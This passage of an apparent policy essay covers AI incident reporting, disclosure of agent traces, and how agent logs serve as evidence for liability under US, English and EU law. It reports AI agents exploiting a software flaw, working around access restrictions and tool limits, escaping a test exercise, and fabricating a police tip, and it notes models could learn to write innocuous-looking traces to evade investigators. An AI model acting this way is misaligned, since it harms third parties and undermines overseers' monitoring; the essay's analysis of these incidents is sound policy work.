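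The reporting period could instead begin when a company *should* have discovered an incident. Companies would then gain less from not knowing about incidents, but a regulator would have to decide how quickly they should search hundreds of millions of transcripts, and how much of their users' conversations they should read to do so. A more workable rule might require developers to search high-risk activity, such as tests with internet access, within a fixed number of days. That duty would be clear, and the regulator could check the search records to see whether a company had met it.

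### Anthropic's October disclosures

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September.

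In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, invented an eyewitness account and submitted it through the tip form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). They didn't prohibit submitting forms, so a guardrail that enforced this list literally might have allowed the tip, unless it classed false information as destructive.

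Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the police then found the submission among the site's tips, marked as spam and never forwarded. Both organisations had held a record of the tip for more than two months without knowing about it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

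The timing also shows why a report should describe what a search was looking for. On 9 September Anthropic had reported that its scan of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe as the four break-ins. The false tip doesn't contradict this, because it was less severe and may not have been in the scanned transcripts. But a reader could easily have taken the September statement to mean there was nothing else to find.

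Probably none of the AI regimes in the table required Anthropic to report the tip, because it caused no death, injury or catastrophic risk and the affected organisation was in the United States. The White House was the first to demand a report of this kind, on the day Anthropic published its account. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that an Anthropic model had also submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

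The Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, then declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but named no penalty or way to enforce the demand. It also didn't define "incident" or say whether "immediately" runs from the event or from its discovery. The demand is therefore broader than any of the laws in the table, but it's hard to say exactly what would breach it.

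Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. This corrective measure leaves the model unchanged, so investigators can still replay what it did.

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their summer incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the Office did so after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

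On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says they could open in December or be delayed until January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

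The companies have a serious argument that the Act doesn't apply. Article 2 covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market but excludes research, testing and development before that point, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that the duty to report serious incidents may therefore not apply.

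One of three possible replies relies on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's *development* as well as from its sale and use. This fits the theory Bloomberg's sources described, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But Article 55 is part of the same Act, so if the exclusion applies to an unreleased model, this duty may not apply either.

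Another reply is that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the incident doesn't fit the Act's definition of such testing well. The Act defines it as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and these agents reached the real world by accidentally escaping a simulated exercise.

The strongest reply concerns models that were already on sale, because testing a model after its release isn't research *before* it reaches the market. Some of OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and two of Anthropic's incidents involved Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. If those versions were available in the EU at the time of the tests, the exclusion looks much weaker for them than for an internal model. The Commission would need the exact model version for each run and the date that version became available in the EU. The Commission also asked whether the breaches affected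 any organisations based in the EU, and the target systems' records could help answer that.

The result would matter beyond these two companies. If the exclusion covers every test of an unreleased model, a developer's most capable systems could cause harm outside the company before the Act required any report. But if it covers no such tests, developers would have to treat ordinary research as regulated activity, which the exclusion was meant to prevent.

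### Publishing agent traces

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has proposed that the law require companies to publish agent traces showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did. His company has good reason to want this, because it depended on OpenAI for any account of the agents' instructions and reasoning.

Publishing traces would let outsiders check a company's account of an incident, including whether it had left out an inconvenient instruction. It could also help victims who don't know they were harmed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the companies its models had attacked knew about the break-ins until late July. If traces were public, an organisation could search them for its own name, accounts or addresses.

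Some of the objections are also strong. Traces from an attack can contain working credentials and instructions for exploiting unpatched flaws. Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its October report to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked it to. Traces may also contain personal data, as the 53 images suggest. Developers would object that full transcripts reveal how they train and test their models, and OpenAI cited intellectual property when it redacted parts of the outside investigators' report.

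Publishing reasoning traces could also weaken the evidence available to later investigations. If every reasoning trace might become public, developers would have a reason to train their models to write traces that look harmless, or to stop storing them. Published traces could also end up in the training data of later models, which might learn from them what investigators look for.

Requiring disclosure to fewer people would avoid much of this. A developer could give the full traces to a regulator or an independent investigator, give each affected organisation the parts that concern it, and publish a redacted version once the organisations have repaired their systems. OpenAI says it already shares technical findings with organisations as it verifies cases, but it decides which cases meet its criteria. A legal duty would take that decision away from OpenAI. The duty would also need to specify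 how developers select the traces, because a search for obvious signs of an attack can miss most of the relevant activity, as OpenAI's first selection did.

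## Using logs to establish responsibility and liability

A redacted trace could show the retailer's customers what happened to their data, but compensation for a fraud would depend on liability, which means owing someone a legal remedy, usually money. Accountability is the broader duty to explain one's conduct and answer for it to a regulator, a customer or the public. A company can have one without the other. Anthropic gave the Philadelphia police an account of its model's false tip although no court had found it liable, and a company that settles a lawsuit may pay without explaining anything.

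Logs help more with accountability than with liability, because accountability requires an explanation, which is mostly a sequence of events. To establish liability, a claimant also has to show whose conduct was at issue, what duty that person or company owed and what harm followed, using evidence a court will accept.

### From a log entry to a person or company

The record of the denied export lists refund-agent-2 as acting for the support-desk account on ticket 48113. To find somebody who might be liable, an investigator has to trace the agent to the account, the account to a person, and often that person to an employer.

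If six employees share the support-desk account, the guardrail log may not show which of them opened the ticket, so the investigator needs sign-in records, a shift rota or a workstation's network address to find out. A customer who sues the retailer may not need to know, because an employer is generally liable for what its staff do in the course of their work. The person's identity matters much more if a prosecutor wants to charge someone, or if the retailer claims that an outsider had stolen the password.

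Chains of sub-agents can hide which account started a task, because each agent's log may record only that agent's immediate caller. If each of three handoffs had an independent 90% chance of leaving a usable link, investigators could trace the whole chain only about 73% of the time.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to individual instances of an AI system, such as one chat session, with information that other parties can look up. One reason for the proposal is that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident.

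Other proposals would record who delegated a task to an agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) extends existing login standards so that an agent carries signed credentials identifying the user, the agent and the limits of the task. RFC 8693, the internet standard for exchanging such credentials, already has a field that can list the current agent and the ones before it. But the earlier agents are listed only for information, and a service is supposed to ignore them when deciding whether to grant access.

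With credentials of this kind, the refund agent's requests would have named an employee instead of a shared account, and could have been limited to the customer on ticket 48113. The database could then have refused requests for any other customer's record. Even if it had allowed them, the log would show that the agent exceeded what the employee had delegated.

A signed delegation proves only that somebody with the employee's login granted it. It doesn't cover work that nobody formally delegated, as when agents in the OpenAI and AISI incidents picked up instructions that other agents had left for them. A permanent identifier would let services track one person's agent across the internet. A pseudonym that the operator must unmask under a court order seems a reasonable compromise.

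Identifying the agent doesn't settle who is liable, because an agent is not a legal person and can't pay damages. Contracts and each company's conduct still matter. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The customer won without any internal log.

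Jake Moffatt sought a reduced bereavement fare from Air Canada after his grandmother died in November 2022. According to the chatbot on the airline's website, Moffatt could travel first and apply for the fare within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the answer, but Air Canada gave the tribunal hearing the dispute no information about how the chatbot worked.

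Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements: a duty of care, a misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and resulting damage. The duty came from the relationship between a company and its customer. The screenshot proved that the statement was made. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, because the airline couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt's prompt and persistent requests for a refund supported the claim of reliance.

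Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission".

Missing records hurt Air Canada's case. The airline relied on contract terms that it never produced, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal drew an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 for each flight. With interest and fees, the award came to 812.02 Canadian dollars.

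An internal log might have helped Air Canada if it had shown that Moffatt read the linked policy before booking, because relying on the chatbot would then have looked less reasonable.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal may accept evidence that a court would exclude. The decision also concerned a statement made directly to the claimant. The retailer's 3,100 customers never saw the refund agent at work, so they have no screenshots and would depend heavily on the retailer's records.

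### What a decision record adds to a negligence claim

Suppose one of those customers loses money to a fraudster and sues the retailer for negligence.

The log is least useful for establishing **duty**, which comes from statute, contract or the relationship between the parties. Courts differ on whether a company owes customers a duty to prevent purely financial loss from a data leak, and a log can't resolve that legal question. At most, the ticket number helps show that the agent was doing the retailer's business.

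A decision record is much more useful on breach, because it shows which control existed and what it did. The court still needs evidence of what a careful retailer would have done, such as how other companies guard their email tools and what that costs. The customer may be unable to rely on later entries. If the retailer adds an email rule on 2 December, for example, US Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the customer from using that change to prove negligence. The customer may still use it to show that such a rule was feasible, if the retailer disputes this.

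**Causation** here concerns whether reasonable care would have prevented the loss. This is often easier to establish than why the agent collected the data. Suppose the court decides a careful retailer would have capped the agent at 500 records a day. The guardrail would have allowed the first five lookups and denied the sixth. A customer whose record was in the first five batches can't blame the loss on the missing cap, but the other 2,600 customers probably can. Telling these groups apart requires a log with customer numbers and the order of the lookups. A rule blocking the email would have protected all 3,100 customers. In either case, the customer also has to show that the fraudster got the data from this email.

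Evidence of **damage** comes almost entirely from elsewhere, mainly bank records.

The retailer's **knowledge** affects whether its care was reasonable and, in some legal systems, whether a court can award punitive damages. A log proves that a warning reached a server, but not that anyone read it. One unread denial means little, since most denials are false alarms. Forty denied bulk exports in a month, all unread, would be much harder to excuse. The best evidence of knowledge is people discussing a warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did after the alert of 27 June.

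A claimant might also quote the agent's reasoning trace to argue that the agent itself knew it was doing harm. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had made contracts at absurd prices, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's knowledge. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules but fits a language model badly, because nobody at the developer chose the particular action. An openly harmful plan in a trace is probably better evidence of what the company could have detected than of what it knew.

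The same entries can support either side.

| Record | The retailer's argument | The customer's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Denied export | A control existed and it worked | The retailer had a warning before any data left |
| 31 permitted lookups | Each was within the normal limit | The limit ignored the total |
| Cap raised from 50 to 100 a week earlier | Staff needed larger lookups | The retailer loosened a control and then had a leak |
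| No entries for the email tool | Nothing had suggested a problem there | The retailer left its most dangerous tool unguarded |
| Earlier denials, closed in seconds | Most were false alarms | The retailer ignored repeated warnings |

The customer seems to have the stronger argument, mainly because of the email tool. If the guardrail had covered every tool and an attacker had found an unusual way past it, the same kind of log could have been the defendant's best evidence.

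### Getting a log admitted in a US court

In a US federal court, the party that offers a log must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can describe the system that produced the log and show that it produces an accurate result. For example, an engineer could explain how the guardrail writes its entries and report how many matched the database's own log.

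The wording of Rule 901(b)(9) arguably confuses whether a record is genuine with whether it is reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 to work out what would happen if the rule were abolished. It cites a warning, from a memo written for the committee that drafts the rules, that abolition could make simple machine output harder to authenticate. Guardrail logs would be a good example of such output.

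The engineer may not have to appear in person. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person authenticate an electronically generated record by certifying it in writing. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies that a person has verified, usually by comparing hashes. An investigator who hashed each file on collection already has hashes to compare the copies against.

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, stresses that a certificate under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability. Neither the certificate nor a hash chain guarantees that a log's contents are true.

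The next obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. The federal rules define a statement as something a *person* asserts, so many courts hold that automatic machine output is not hearsay. Furman's committee reasons that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the rule exists to allow cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. On this view, the time, rule and result in a decision record raise no hearsay problem. A supervisor's typed reason for approving an action does raise one, because it is a person's assertion.

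The usual way around that problem is the business-records exception in Rule 803(6), which has several conditions:

- Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time.
- The company kept the record in the course of a regular activity.
- Making such records was the company's regular practice.
- The other side has not shown that the source or the method was untrustworthy.

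Approval notes that staff enter every day should qualify as business records, but a timeline that the retailer's staff put together after the bank's call on 1 December probably wouldn't. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as an ordinary business record because the railway had made it mainly for litigation.

The exception matters most to a retailer that offers its own records in its defence. A customer rarely needs it, because the hearsay rule generally doesn't stop a customer from using the retailer's own statements against the retailer.

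A jury could not realistically read 1,300 transcripts, but Rule 1006 lets a party present a summary of voluminous records if it makes the originals available to the other side. AI analysts made mistakes in the OpenAI inquiry, so the other side would have good reason to check such a summary closely.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods. It isn't clear that the same test applies when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert, for instance through an employee who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a draft Rule 707 that would apply the Rule 702 standards to such output.

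The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the draft. According to Furman, most commenters thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no current problem for it to solve. The committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. Under the new version, a party offering AI output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though other proof would suffice in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to notify the other side.

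The redraft covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It would probably not cover the denied export, since anyone can compare a request with a limit of 100. A classifier's conclusion that an action was probably data theft looks much more like an expert's opinion, as does an AI analyst's finding that an agent was hiding something.

In its draft note, the committee suggests that judges ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A company that had stored the classifier's version and exact input would be much better able to answer these questions. The committee adds that a process nobody can explain should usually fail the test unless, for example, validation studies show a low error rate. The permission checkers' high miss rates on ambiguous tasks would make a low error rate hard to show.

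Critics worried that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replying that "the status quo already allows this." The Justice Department, by contrast, said that existing rules were enough.

In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start date for Federal Rule of Evidence 707 more than three years away. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from LCJ, which campaigns on civil court rules, describes a symposium that the committee scheduled for October 2026 to consider whether the rule is necessary. Around the start of November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. For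 now, judges must apply the existing rules to classifier output.

The committee is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. Under the draft, a party claiming that generative AI fabricated an item would first need evidence of it. The other side would then have to prove the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee sees little urgency. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced such a challenge.

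The draft's definition includes text, so it could cover agent records. A party that found a falsified tool call, like those in the Hugging Face attack, could argue that the whole transcript needs the stricter proof.

### Sanctions for lost data

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs electronic evidence that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost because it failed to take reasonable steps. The rule applies only if the data cannot be restored or replaced, so it may not apply if the guardrail vendor still has a copy.

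If the loss of data harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. Before telling the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable, or deciding the case against the party that lost it, the judge must find that this party intended to deprive the other of the evidence; gross carelessness is not enough.

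The dates matter in the retailer's case. It deleted its debug logs on 10 November, three weeks before it learned of the leak. If it had no reason to expect a lawsuit then, the rule provides no remedy for the customers. Its operational logs were due for deletion on 3 December, two days after the bank's call, when it clearly should have expected claims. If it forgot to stop the deletion, the court can order the milder measures. If an email shows that a manager decided to let the deletion run, the court may tell the jury to assume the logs were unfavorable to the retailer.

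### England and the Horizon convictions

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record's accuracy. The presumption replaced section 69 on the recommendation of the Law Commission, an official law-reform body. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the burden moves to the party relying on it.

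From 1999, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch operators and staff for theft and fraud because its Horizon accounting system showed shortfalls. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* describes how the Post Office relied on that presumption in those cases. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the total at more than 900 wrongful prosecutions.

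In December 2019, in a civil case brought by former postmasters, Mr Justice Fraser found that errors in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. He also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could change branch accounts remotely. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions.

Horizon had two problems that also affect agent logs. Some entries were false when the system wrote them, and someone other than the named user could have made others. The presumption made both problems worse, because a postmaster needed evidence of software faults to rebut it, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults.

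Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence in January 2025. In February 2026, peers debated an amendment that would have removed the presumption and restored a version of section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Successive governments had resisted this change because nearly every criminal case involves computer evidence, so a stricter rule could delay prosecutions. The objection is serious because few cases depend on whether a phone recorded a text message correctly.

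By March the government was planning to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which control how criminal courts manage cases. In the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, one peer welcomed the plan but complained that it left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could challenge a computer's output without proper access to the system behind it. The bill became law on 29 April.

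According to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), the ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. A decision record contains both, because it records the time and the requested action, while the software generates the "deny" result. The distinction matters because a prosecutor in a Horizon case, for example, could have presented a branch's accounts as a recording of what the postmaster had typed.

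PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, also separates rule-based systems from complex probabilistic ones. This distinction is useful for guardrails because "working properly" has a clear meaning for a cap of 100 records but a much less clear one for a classifier, which can run exactly as designed and still allow an action it should have stopped. The presumption also doesn't cover whether a log is complete.

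A customer's claim against the retailer would be civil, and peers asked for the same changes to the civil rules. Civil claimants are usually in a better position than the postmasters were, because they can ask the court to order the other side to disclose its system records.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Products already on the market by that date stay under the 1985 directive, so a version's release date could decide which rules apply.

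Suppose a coding agent deletes a family's only copies of its photographs. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. The family would have to prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Most of the evidence would be on the developer's servers.

Under Article 9, if the family presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help with a log of thousands of entries. The developer can request evidence from the family in the same way.

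Article 10 then eases the burden of proof. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

1. The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose.
2. The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The directive's recitals give a product that lacks legally required logging as an example of the second situation. For high-risk AI systems, this could give Article 12 of the AI Act more force than a fine would, but not before December 2027.

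The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the family shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and a complete log with a replay would be a good way to do so.

The directive would do little for the retailer's customers. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. A leak doesn't destroy data, and purely financial loss and breaches of privacy aren't covered. Customers in the EU would have a stronger claim under Article 82 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can count as damage. It also held that the organisation has to prove that its security was appropriate, so the retailer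 would need its guardrail log more than the customers would.

Logs may also be deleted before a claimant sues. The AI Act requires them to be kept for at least six months. Under the new directive, claimants have three years to sue from when they should have known of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer, and generally up to ten years from when the product reached the market.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a causal link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. Without it, such claims depend on each country's rules of evidence.

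### Benavides v. Tesla

A right to disclosure helps a claimant only if the other side finds the records. On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Tesla Model S drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee had bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

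The car had sent video and sensor data from the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then removed its own copy. Tesla later told the plaintiffs that it couldn't find the data. The plaintiffs' experts recovered evidence of the upload from the car's computer, and Tesla then located the file. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

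Whichever account is right, one party controlled the original record, the only other copy and the information needed to find them. The plaintiffs succeeded because the car still existed and they could pay specialists to examine it. Customers of a company that runs an agent on rented servers would have no such object. The closest thing they could examine would be a record held by another company, such as a mail host or a model provider.

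In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). Tesla had argued that the driver was entirely at fault. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, as Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports. The verdict doesn't show how much the dispute over the data influenced the jury, which also heard criticism of how Tesla marketed Autopilot.

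Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a 9 July brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive award to about $129 million, three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also backs Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending in August.

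### Do lawsuits discourage logging?

If courts use guardrail logs against the companies that keep them, companies may keep fewer. A claimant could use a log as a time-stamped list of ignored warnings, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to log less. Reuters reported that lawyers discouraged OpenAI's investigators from looking further, which the company denies. The report suggests how such advice could work.

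Adverse presumptions are the main legal response to missing logs. Suppose a company expects its logs to prove it at fault in a share *f* of future disputes, and expects to lose a share *s* of them if it has no logs. If only court costs matter, the presumption works when *f* is smaller than *s*, because the company then gains from keeping logs.

If claimants have to prove everything themselves, *s*, the share of disputes a company loses when it has no logs, might be 10%. A company at fault in 30% of its disputes would then be better off without logs. If a presumption raises *s* to 60%, the same company would be better off keeping them, but one that expects to be at fault in 80% of its disputes would still prefer to have none. Presumptions therefore work best on fairly careful companies, and careless ones need a direct legal duty to keep logs, with penalties.

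The existing presumptions also penalize companies more reliably for destroying or withholding records than for never creating them. Rule 37(e) doesn't apply to a company that has always deleted its logs after seven days and had no reason to expect a lawsuit. Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it doesn't cover logs that were never created. The presumption for excessive difficulty might fill that gap, but courts have yet to apply it. A more direct rule would presume against a company that lacked records a careful operator would have kept. Courts would then need to know which records careful operators keep, which makes finished logging standards more important.

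Even without claimants, companies need logs to repair faults, satisfy customers and recover money from a supplier whose component failed. Air Canada lost on two points because it produced no documents. A company that installed a good guardrail would likewise struggle to prove it without records.

The discouragement probably affects candid analysis more than raw logs, because a company can stop doing internal reviews more easily than it can stop keeping records its engineers use every day. US law on air accidents treats analysis and facts differently. Claimants can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report in a lawsuit for damages, but they can generally use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI incidents could protect a company's written speculation about why its agent misbehaved, while still giving people the agent harmed access to the decision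 records, transcripts and execution records.
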